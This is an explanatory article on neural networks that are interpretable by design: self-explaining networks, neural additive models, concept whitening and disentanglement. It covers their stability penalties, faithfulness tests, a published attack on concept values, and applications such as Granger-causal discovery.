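# Self-explaining networks, neural additive models, concept whitening and disentanglement

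## What does it mean for a network to be interpretable by design?

A neural network is interpretable by design when its own structure explains its predictions. Most neural networks lack this property. Engineers train them to be accurate, and explaining a prediction requires running a separate method on the trained model to produce a post-hoc explanation. Researchers have tried to avoid this extra step with four approaches: self-explaining neural networks, neural additive models, concept whitening and disentangled representations. These approaches are easiest to understand by comparison with linear regression, an older and simpler tool, because each keeps some of the properties that make a regression readable and gives up the others to gain flexibility.

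### Networks, layers and latent spaces

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or a patient's age, temperature and blood counts. The function works in stages called layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple nonlinear rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without the nonlinear rule, fifty layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

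A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs. If there are 512, each input corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. Each dimension is a latent axis. Similar inputs tend to lie close together in this space. But ordinary training doesn't assign a meaning to any single axis, and the information that a photograph shows an airplane may be spread across hundreds of axes.

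Training sets a network's weights. The engineer picks a loss, a formula for how far a prediction is from the right answer, and an algorithm changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over many examples. Training optimizes only what the loss measures, so a designer who wants a readable model can change the architecture, meaning which layers there are and how they connect, or add a penalty for unreadable behaviour to the loss. A heavy penalty can reduce accuracy.

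### Explaining a model afterwards

There are many post-hoc methods for explaining a model that already exists. LIME fits a small, simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. A saliency map highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) acknowledge in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that such methods may be the only option for a model that is already trained.

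An explanation of a black-box model may not match what the model computes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation which matched the model everywhere would be the model, so nobody would need the original. The explanation therefore differs from the model in some cases. If a simple explanation model agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

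Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs can misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in the available data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would get a false idea of how the first model works. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US parole and bail decisions. ProPublica built a linear model of the score, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin considers it entirely possible that the score depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal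 history.

Saliency maps show which regions of an image the output is sensitive to, but not what the network does with those regions. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes it harder to argue that better post-hoc methods will avoid problems like these, at least for one popular family of methods, which includes SHAP and the gradient-based method Integrated Gradients. Methods in this family are complete, meaning that the scores for all features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on some set of reference inputs, called the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the model is a plain sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get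 alone. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only such scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Part of the reason is that the scores depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the input being explained.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it does not show that SHAP misleads on any particular model, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. To avoid these failures, a user with a precisely stated question can query the model many times with altered inputs and look at the outputs. Another option is to use a linear model, for which most attribution methods give correct answers.

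### Building the explanation in

In a model that is interpretable by design, the user reads the same numbers that produce the prediction, so the explanation doesn't depend on a second model that could be wrong. Rudin disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate, reporting that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results made it possible to find and correct errors in the data, which improved performance significantly. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

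Designing a network to be interpretable does not guarantee that it is. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats inherent interpretability as a claim until someone proves it, and calls for the same tests that post-hoc methods face. Its example is attention, a mechanism in language models that computes how heavily each word counts at a given step. Researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect what drives the output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason why built-in explanations can fail. A designer can add a component that outputs a "contribution" for every feature, but without further constraints those numbers may encode spurious correlations or depend on several features at once.

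### The template: a linear model

Suppose a linear regression predicts the monthly rent of a flat in euros from three features:

rent = 300 + 10 × (area in square metres) − 40 × (distance to the station in kilometres) + 60 × (1 if there is a balcony, 0 if not)

For a 50-square-metre flat that is two kilometres from the station and has a balcony, the prediction is 300 + 500 − 80 + 60 = 780. These four terms are the whole computation, so they fully explain the prediction.

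Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why a model of this kind is readable. Its inputs are measured features, so each has a plain meaning. Each input has one weight, whose sign and size give the direction and strength of its effect. The contributions add up without mixing, so a reader can interpret the 500 for area without considering the balcony. A reader can therefore see directly how changing one input would change the prediction. Moving the flat one kilometre closer to the station raises the predicted rent by 40, whatever the other features are.

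*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a much-cited test of post-hoc methods, starts from the observation that for a model with two weights, the gradient-based explanation is just the pair of weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation. The test extends this to deep networks by replacing the trained weights with random ones, in one layer or in all of them, and comparing the saliency maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot reflect what the network learned.

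The template is only as readable as its inputs. A regression on 150,000 pixel values would be just as exact, but a person would learn almost nothing from it. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges the same limit for additive models and shallow decision trees. The template is also rigid. Every square metre adds 10 euros, whether it is the twentieth or the two-hundredth, and a balcony adds 60 whether it overlooks a noisy main road or a park.

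Self-explaining neural networks keep the sum and signed weights of a linear model, but a network computes the weights, called relevance scores, for each input. Area might get a weight of 14 for a flat in the centre and 7 for one in a village. For images, the weights apply to a short list of concepts instead of pixels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that if the weights could change freely from one input to the next, the model would be no more interpretable than any deep network, so they add a penalty to the loss that encourages the weights to vary slowly as the input changes.

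Neural additive models still sum contributions from the original features, but they replace each weight with a curve called the feature's shape function. The contribution of area, for example, can rise steeply up to 40 square metres and then flatten out. Agarwal and colleagues stress that a plot of these curves describes exactly how the model computes a prediction. The tradeoff is that the basic form cannot express interactions, such as a balcony whose value depends on the street.

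Concept whitening resembles regression more loosely. It keeps only regression's meaningful inputs, and moves them inside the network by reshaping the latent space of one hidden layer so that chosen axes line up with named concepts such as "airplane" or "bed". Later layers combine these axes in the usual opaque way. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) acknowledge that the method gives some insight into what a network is doing but not a full understanding of its computations.

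Disentanglement also aims at meaningful axes, but usually no one names them beforehand. It assumes that a few factors of variation, such as an object's position, size and colour, generated the data, and it looks for a latent space in which each axis captures at most one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training on unlabelled data cannot find such axes without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

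### What counts as a good explanation

In all this work, a concept is a property that a person can name or recognise and that some number in the model represents. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define it as a pair consisting of the variable the model computes with and the description a human reads. The description can fail to match what the variable represents. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so a user could predict exactly what happens when the variable changes and still misunderstand what it stands for.

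Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what actually drives the model's output. In the rent model, the explanation attributes 500 euros to area, and deleting the area term lowers the prediction by 500. An explanation that attributed 400 to the balcony would be unfaithful, since deleting that term lowers the prediction by only 60. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test networks in the same way. They remove features one at a time, record how far the probability of the predicted class falls, and check whether the falls correlate with the relevance scores. However, a network may never have been trained on images with a black patch, so its response to one may reveal little about the feature underneath. For this reason, Madsen and colleagues' definition requires that training covered the altered inputs.

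A convincing explanation may not be faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. Asking people whether an explanation looks sensible therefore doesn't test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect perfect faithfulness to remain unattainable and would rather measure faithfulness on a scale.

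Faithfulness is about how well an explanation describes the model, not the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful account of a perfectly accurate model does not establish how the phenomenon works. They write about post-hoc methods, but the point seems to apply to self-explaining models too. The rent model adds 60 euros for a balcony, but building one might not raise the rent by 60 euros, since flats with balconies may also be newer.

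Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. To show that post-hoc explanations can be unstable, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a little noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The network's predicted probability changed by at most one part in ten thousand, but the explanations changed considerably. They measure instability by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input and searching nearby inputs for the largest ratio. This ratio is always zero for the weights of a linear regression. A low ratio is not good in itself, because if the model's behaviour changes abruptly between two similar inputs, a faithful explanation must too.

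The purity of a single latent axis is how well it separates examples of its assigned concept from everything else. It is usually measured by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen example of the concept scores higher on the axis than a randomly chosen example of something else. Suppose two airplane pictures score 0.9 and 0.4 on the "airplane" axis, and three other pictures score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The airplane picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect axis has an AUC of 1 and a useless one about 0.5. AUC depends only on how the axis ranks the pictures, so it doesn't measure whether later layers use the axis or whether the same information also sits elsewhere in the latent space.

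Identifiability means that the data and the assumptions determine a quantity uniquely, up to harmless changes. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) gives an example of a harmless change, in which adding a constant to one feature's curve and subtracting it from another's leaves every prediction the same. Agarwal and colleagues remove this freedom by shifting each curve so that it averages zero over the training data. The ambiguity is more serious when two features carry the same information. Suppose the rent table has two identical columns for area. The weight of 10 can then split into 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 25 and −15, and no amount of data with identical columns can distinguish these models, because they all predict the same rents. Each model's weights faithfully describe its own arithmetic, but the weights differ on which column matters,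 and in the last case one of the columns appears to lower the rent.

### What "at scale" means

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from small problems. Larger problems may have more features, or larger and more varied images. Agarwal and colleagues note that a whole additive model with few inputs fits on a single page. With 1,000 features there are 1,000 curves, and 499,500 possible pairwise interactions to consider adding. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola worked with handwritten digits and the tiny colour photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset, and named larger image datasets, speech and language as the natural next step. Chen and colleagues used Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, but their main tests aligned only three or seven concepts at a time.

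Large models can also use the linear template. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its score for each possible next piece of text is a sum of contributions from individual concepts plus a remainder. Only this last step follows the template, and the earlier layers remain opaque.

Labels may be the tightest constraint. Concept whitening needs someone to supply example pictures for every concept. Madsen and colleagues found no concept library large enough for a language model's training data, so they built an automatic pipeline that produced more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Even so, Steerling-8B's sum includes a remainder for whatever those concepts miss, and this remainder has no human-readable name.

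## How does a self-explaining neural network build its explanation?

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes two lists of numbers from each input: concept values, which measure how strongly each concept is present, and relevance scores. The model multiplies each concept value by its relevance score and combines the products into a prediction. The explanation consists of these same concept values and relevance scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola developed this design by making a linear model more flexible one part at a time and working out what would keep it readable.

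### From fixed weights to concepts

A linear model has the form f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀, where the x's are features and the θ's are fixed weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first let the weights depend on the input. Leaving out the constant, the model becomes

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ

and a neural network computes all the weights θ(x). Without a restriction, these weights mean little. With a single feature, setting θ(x) = F(x)/x reproduces any function F (except at zero), and a reader who sees this "weight" learns nothing about how F behaves. If the weights have to vary slowly, the model acts like a linear model around each input, though not across all inputs at once.

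The next step is to replace the raw features with a short list of concept values, h₁(x) to hₖ(x). A doctor checking a scan for a tumour, for example, considers how rough, irregular or elongated the tissue looks. An expert can design the functions that compute such concepts, or the network can learn them. A concept value can also be a sum over a group of features, or the distance to a stored example. If the features already have clear meanings, h(x) can be x itself.

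Finally, they replace the sum with a more general function g, called the aggregator:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

A model of this form counts as self-explaining if it meets five conditions, in which zᵢ stands for the product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x).

| Condition | Requirement | How a designer meets it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | g is monotone and completely additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions, one per product | Choice of g |
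| P2 | ∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0, so raising a product never lowers the output | Choice of g |
| P3 | θ is locally difference bounded by h, a limit on how fast the relevance scores change | A penalty during training |
| P4 | Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x | Choice or training of the concepts |
| P5 | k, the number of concepts, is small | Choice of k |

Plain addition satisfies P1 and P2, as does a sum with fixed positive weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used only plain addition in their experiments, which therefore provide no evidence about other aggregators. P4 has no formula because whether a concept is interpretable depends on the people who read it.

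### One prediction, worked through

Suppose a SENN estimates the probability that an image shows a handwritten 7, using three concepts. The numbers here are invented.

| Concept | Value h | Relevance score θ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Horizontal bar at the top | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

The products add up to 2.7, which a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−2.7), turns into a probability of about 0.94. The explanation consists of the three pairs of concept value and relevance score, and a reader needs both numbers in each pair. The closed loop has the largest relevance score in magnitude, but it hardly affects this prediction because the image contains almost no loop. If the classifier had to choose among all ten digits, each concept would have ten relevance scores, one per digit, and the explanation would normally show those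 for the predicted digit.

The table accounts for the total of 2.7 exactly, but it doesn't explain why the loop's score is −3.0 rather than −1.0. A SENN computes that score with a neural network that is as opaque as any other. In a review that NeurIPS (2018) later made public, a peer reviewer objected that using a network for θ(x) "just moves the uninterpretability". The reviewer also complained that the weights hold only in a small region around one input, whereas a person usually wants to know how that input compares with the rest of the data. Both points seem right to me as descriptions of the design.

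### How the network learns its concepts

When no expert supplies the concepts, the network has to learn them during training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want these concepts to preserve the relevant information in the input, overlap little, and be immediately understandable to people.

The concept encoder, the network that computes h(x), is trained as half of an autoencoder so that the concepts preserve information about the input x. The encoder compresses x into a few numbers, and a second network, the decoder, is trained to rebuild x from them. The loss rises if the rebuilt image x̂ differs greatly from x, so the encoder has to keep the information the decoder needs. A sparsity penalty limits overlap between concepts by pushing most concept values towards zero for any one input.

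Neither penalty gives a concept a name. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead show the training examples with the highest values for each concept, and the reader has to work out what those examples share. In their digit classifier, the examples for one concept seemed to share a diagonal stroke, common in 7s, and those for another were mostly stylised 2s. On CIFAR10, the learned concepts mainly reflected dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. When one network mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". This helps diagnose the error, but colours and stripes are very different from the concepts a person would use to describe a deer.

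Later papers often call the concept encoder the conceptizer and the network that computes the relevance scores the parametrizer. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025), for example, uses these names.

### How training keeps the relevance scores steady

P3 requires the relevance scores to be locally difference bounded by the concepts. This means that for every input x₀ there are a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that every input x within δ of x₀ satisfies

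‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If L is 2 and the concept values change by 0.1, the relevance scores can change by at most 0.2. If the concept values do not change, the scores cannot change either. Both δ and L may differ between inputs, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought a single bound for all inputs could be too restrictive for real data.

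The definition allows L to be any finite number. When the concepts are the raw features, ordinary neural networks already satisfy the definition, since their outputs cannot change infinitely fast. In practice, stability depends on keeping the changes small, so the loss includes a penalty on large changes.

The penalty comes from the chain rule of calculus. Suppose first that the output depended on the input only through the concept values z = h(x). The chain rule would then give

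∇ₓf = ∇_z f · Jₕ(x)

Here ∇ₓf lists how fast the output changes with each input feature, and ∇_z f lists how fast it changes with each concept. Jₕ(x), the Jacobian of h, is a table of how fast each concept changes with each feature. In a model that is linear in its concepts, ∇_z f is simply the list of weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore want θ(x) to match ∇_z f, but they find this hard to enforce directly. They substitute θ(x) for ∇_z f in the equation instead, and penalise the difference between the two sides:

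L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for computing slopes in neural networks, can calculate every part of this expression.

For a model with one feature, let h(x) = x and θ(x) = x, so that f(x) = x². At x = 3 the relevance score is 3, but the output rises at a rate of 6, because increasing x also increases the relevance score. The penalty is the difference, 3. More generally, when the aggregator is a sum, the penalty equals ‖h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)‖ by the product rule. This is the combined rate of change of the relevance scores, with each score's change multiplied by its concept value. These weighted changes can cancel and leave the penalty at zero, so a low penalty doesn't guarantee P3.

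The network can also lower the penalty by moving complexity into the concepts. With h(x) = x² and θ(x) = 1, the output is still x², but the penalty is zero everywhere. The relevance score is constant, but the reader has to understand a more complicated concept.

The full loss has three terms:

L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

L_y measures prediction errors against the correct answer y, L_θ is the stability penalty, and L_h measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the input. The engineer chooses λ and ξ to set how much stability and reconstruction count relative to accuracy. The sparsity penalty on the concepts is added to the reconstruction error.

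The stability penalty takes a lot of computation because it requires Jacobians throughout training. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) reports that this made training SENNs infeasible with the time and computing resources available. Ji and colleagues note that several later models follow the SENN framework but depart from its original gradient constraint.

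### Accuracy in the 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first checked whether the design reduced accuracy. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, a SENN classified 99.11% of test images correctly without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried, λ = 1. On the COMPAS data, a SENN with the raw features as concepts reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression, a linear classifier. On CIFAR10 it reached 78.56%, which they considered on par with regularised models of the same size.

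These results show that the extra structure did little harm to performance on small problems in 2018. They don't show how a self-explaining network would compare with a strong image classifier, and two of the NeurIPS reviewers asked for evidence on harder tasks or competitive results. In every experiment, the network for the relevance scores was more complex than the concept encoder, so most of the model's capacity was in the part that the explanation leaves opaque.

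### Testing faithfulness by removing concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's faithfulness test compares relevance scores with the fall in probability after each removal. In a SENN, they could remove a concept by setting its relevance score to zero instead of covering part of the image with a black patch.

In the invented example, removing the diagonal stroke lowers the total from 2.7 to 0.9 and the probability from 0.94 to 0.71. Removing the bar lowers the probability to 0.82, and removing the loop raises it slightly, to 0.95. The correlation between these changes and the three relevance scores is about 0.93.

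This test is easier for a SENN than for LIME or SHAP, the post-hoc methods in the comparison. Setting θᵢ to zero removes exactly θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) from the total, so the measured effect includes the relevance score as a factor. The effect and the score can still disagree when the concept value hᵢ(x) is negative or close to zero. Even perfect agreement would show only that the scores describe the final sum, not that the "diagonal stroke" concept responds to diagonal strokes.

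### Testing stability by searching for the worst case

To compare stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the largest instability ratio near each test input. For a SENN, this ratio was the change in relevance scores divided by the change in concept values. For the other methods, it was the change in the explanation divided by the change in the raw input.

They could search efficiently for a SENN's worst case by following gradients. LIME and SHAP don't provide usable gradients, so for the post-hoc methods they used Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial point based on the results so far. They allowed 40 trials for LIME, which is slow, and 200 for the others.

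SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than all the other methods, including LIME, SHAP and several saliency methods. This result is more convincing because the search for SENN's failures used a more powerful method than the search for the others'. It is harder to interpret when the concepts are learned, because SENN's ratio then divides by a distance between concept values, while the other methods' ratios divide by a distance between images, which is in different units. On the data tables, where the concepts were the raw features, the ratios are directly comparable.

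The penalty accounted for much of the stability. Without it, a SENN trained on MNIST gave highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations for slightly altered copies of the same digit. A small penalty (λ = 0.0002) made them more consistent. On COMPAS, the penalty also made the explanations more similar for two people whose records differed only in race. As the penalty increased, explanations generally became more stable and predictions less accurate, although accuracy often rose a little at first.

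In a companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied the same kind of search to post-hoc methods alone. They found an altered photograph of a bull mastiff that looked almost identical to the original. The classifier's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed markedly. Methods that query the model with altered inputs, such as LIME, tended to be less stable than those based on gradients.

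In the companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also consider whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and suggest that this depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer looking for bugs may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that persist across similar inputs.

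### Using relevance scores to find links between time series

Learned concepts are hard to check, but some applications don't need them. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) uses past measurements as the concepts, so each concept has a known meaning.

They aimed to find which of several time series influence which others. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other's future, given the past of all the remaining series. Elvira (2026) emphasises in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that this is a claim about prediction and need not reflect a real cause. For instance, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure. If researchers record only those two, one may appear to Granger-cause the other even if neither affects the other.

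The usual linear method, vector autoregression, predicts each series as a weighted sum of recent values of all the series. A nonzero weight from one series to another indicates a Granger-causal link. Marcinkevičs and Vogt let neural networks compute the weights from the past values:

xₜ = Ψ₁(xₜ₋₁)xₜ₋₁ + … + Ψ_K(xₜ₋K)xₜ₋K + noise

Here xₜ lists the values of all the series at time t, and K is the number of past steps the model uses. Each Ψ is a table of relevance scores with one entry for every ordered pair of series, so 20 series require 400 scores for each past step. The model is called GVAR, for generalised vector autoregression.

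They replaced the original stability penalty with one on changes in the scores between consecutive moments, and added a sparsity penalty to push unnecessary scores towards zero. They measured a link's strength by taking the median size of its score over time at each delay and keeping the largest of these medians. They then trained a second model on the data in reverse order, where the links should point the other way. To decide which links were strong enough to count as real, they chose the cutoff that made the two models agree best.

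Marcinkevičs and Vogt tested GVAR on simulations in which they knew the true links, including Lorenz 96, a set of equations often used as a benchmark for such methods. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true links found and the share of absent links correctly rejected. In a strongly nonlinear version of Lorenz 96 with 20 variables, GVAR scored 0.885 and linear vector autoregression scored 0.585. But on simulated brain scans, GVAR scored 0.652 and a competing neural method scored 0.728.

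The relevance scores were most useful for finding whether an effect was positive or negative. In a simulation of ten predator and ten prey species, more prey increase the number of predators, and more predators reduce the number of prey. GVAR's balanced accuracy was 0.932 for positive effects and 0.999 for negative ones, better than all five competing methods. Most of those methods infer links from weights inside the network, and the sign of a weight may not match the sign of the effect.

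GVAR did less well in later tests on other data. In *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that it still performed almost perfectly on Lorenz 96, with AUCs of at least 0.975. On five simulated gene networks, however, its AUCs were between 0.55 and 0.67, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On data from a chemical process with 31 variables, its map of links differed from the true one in 174 places, compared with 35 for Liu and colleagues' own method.

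Their method trains one ordinary network to predict all the series and measures how sensitive each prediction is to each past value, with a penalty that pushes most sensitivities towards zero. It outperformed GVAR on every dataset they tried, so finding the links did not require a separate network for relevance scores. But it averages the absolute values of the sensitivities, which discards the signs that GVAR recovered in the predator-prey simulation.

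## Do self-explaining networks stay stable and readable when tested?

The products in a self-explaining network always add up to its prediction, because the model computes the prediction from them, but this alone guarantees very little about the explanation.

### What the sum guarantees

When the concepts are the raw features, the model is f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, the sum of every feature times its relevance score. The trick of setting θ(x) = F(x)/x, which reproduces any function F of one feature, extends to any number of features:

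θ(x) = F(x)x / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. Then, for every input except zero,

θ(x)ᵀx = F(x) · xᵀx / ‖x‖² = F(x)

Every function therefore fits the SENN formula, and the relevance scores can be badly wrong. Suppose F(x) = x₁ and the input is (1, 3). The scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so the contributions are 0.1 and 0.9. They add up to the correct output of 1, but the second feature gets 90% of the credit even though it has no effect on the output.

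The stability penalty detects this case. When h(x) = x, the penalty is ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖, the gap between the function's slopes and the relevance scores. The slopes here are (1, 0), so the penalty is about 0.95. Scores of (1, 0) would reduce it to zero.

However, scores can have zero penalty and still be unstable. Consider a network that replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU rule) and adds no constants, called biases, in any layer. Multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies every layer's output by c, so f(cx) = c f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

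∇f(x)ᵀx = f(x)

This network is already in SENN form, with θ(x) = ∇f(x), and its penalty is zero wherever the slopes exist. But the slopes are constant only within regions of the input space, and they can jump at the boundaries. For example, a small network of this kind can compute the larger of two numbers, with scores of (1, 0) when the first is larger and (0, 1) when the second is. Changing the input from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) leaves the output at 1.01 but switches the scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

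No finite L can bound such a jump, so condition P3 fails at the boundary. This problem is unlikely to show up in training, because the penalty is computed at individual examples, which almost never lie exactly on a boundary. If a separate continuous network computes θ, as in the 2018 experiments, the scores cannot jump, but they can change steeply in a narrow gap between training examples. A low penalty on the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee a stable explanation for a new input.

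### An attack on the concepts

The penalty also leaves the concept values, which are half of the explanation, unprotected. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked these values instead of the relevance scores. They used the original SENN code to train a model with 12 concepts on MNIST. For each image they attacked, they chose a target image of a different digit, then searched for a small change that would bring the first image's concept values close to the target's without changing the predicted digit. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of this size is visible, but the digit remains easy to recognise.

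In Zheng and colleagues' main example, the network still classified an altered 9 as a 9, but the altered image's concept values were close to those of a 2. The relevance scores barely changed, which surprised the researchers because they had expected the scores to change as if the input were a 2.

They then ran the attack on the whole test set and measured distances between lists of concept values. Before the attack, an image was much closer to its nearest neighbour of the same digit than to its nearest neighbour of another digit. After the attack, the distance to another digit was typically smaller than the normal distance within a class, although the attack used only 100 randomly chosen target images.

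Stable relevance scores cannot prevent this. P3 limits the change in θ relative to the change in h, but does not limit h itself. If h changes a lot and θ hardly changes, the instability ratio from the 2018 experiments is close to zero, so this failure counts as nearly perfect stability.

The prediction can stay the same when the concept values change, because many lists of values give the same total. In the invented example of a handwritten 7, changing the concept values from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to 1.5, 0.2 and 0.2 leaves the total at 2.7, but a reader would now see a very strong diagonal stroke and almost no horizontal bar.

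Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, an older network that compares an image with 15 learned example digits. Its weights are constant, so its instability ratio is zero for every input. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was 0.23 and 0.34 away from the two learned 2s. Afterward, those distances were 1.29 and 1.12, and the closest learned digit was a 0, at 0.94. The network still classified the image as a 2. Zheng and colleagues suggested training on attacked images or penalizing how fast the concept values change with the input.

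### Are the explanations readable?

In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues (2020), four graduate students at the University of Amsterdam, tried to reproduce the 2018 results. They wrote the software from scratch, partly because the public code seemed to contain a major bug. Their networks reached similar accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but strengthening the stability penalty reduced accuracy significantly more than the original paper had reported. They also struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense, and the ones they found were not typical. They did not conclude that the original results were wrong, since many details of an experiment can affect its outcome.

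*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) reports somewhat more encouraging results. It compares the five concepts learned by a SENN trained on MNIST with four human concepts (loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature). One learned concept tended to matter for the same images as vertical lines, with a correlation of 0.71. Another matched horizontal lines, and a third matched loops. The other two matched none of the four well, so a reader would have to guess what they mean, even on a dataset as simple as handwritten digits.

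Elbaghdadi and colleagues blame the way the network learns and displays its concepts. Showing the images with the highest values for a concept is arbitrary, because one could equally show those with the lowest values and reach a different interpretation. The sparsity penalty also doesn't stop a single concept from mixing properties such as thickness and roundness.

Their fix, DiSENN, replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE, an autoencoder whose training encourages the latent axes to vary independently. To see what a concept means, the user changes its value step by step, and the decoder draws the resulting images. In one example, a blob gradually opened into a 7 and then became a diagonal stroke. This shows more of what a concept means than a handful of extreme examples does, but some concepts still overlapped.

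The problem disappears if the inputs are already readable. In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, a team at Ericsson Research used 13 measurements, such as signal strength and the load on each base station, directly as concepts. Their SENN chose which base stations a phone should connect to and scored 1.805 on average, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best existing rule of thumb. Performance fell as they strengthened the stability penalty, as it had in the Amsterdam experiments.

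### Repairing the concept encoder

Most later designs change the concept encoder. *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by Günther, Höhn and Schnuck, addresses the instability that Zheng and colleagues found. An earlier post from the same project, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, introduces VaeSENN, which uses two β-VAEs. The first learns style, such as the slant of a digit, and passes it to the second one's decoder, so the concepts don't have to encode it. VaeSENN's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR10 was similar to a SENN's, and its decoder produced more recognisable digits from slightly altered concept values. But the concepts were not clearly more distinct from one another.

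The follow-up model, VSiamSENN, trains on three images at a time: the image to classify, another of the same class and one of a different class. The loss pulls the concept values of the first two together and pushes those of the third away. It also includes the penalty on fast-changing concepts that Zheng and colleagues had proposed.

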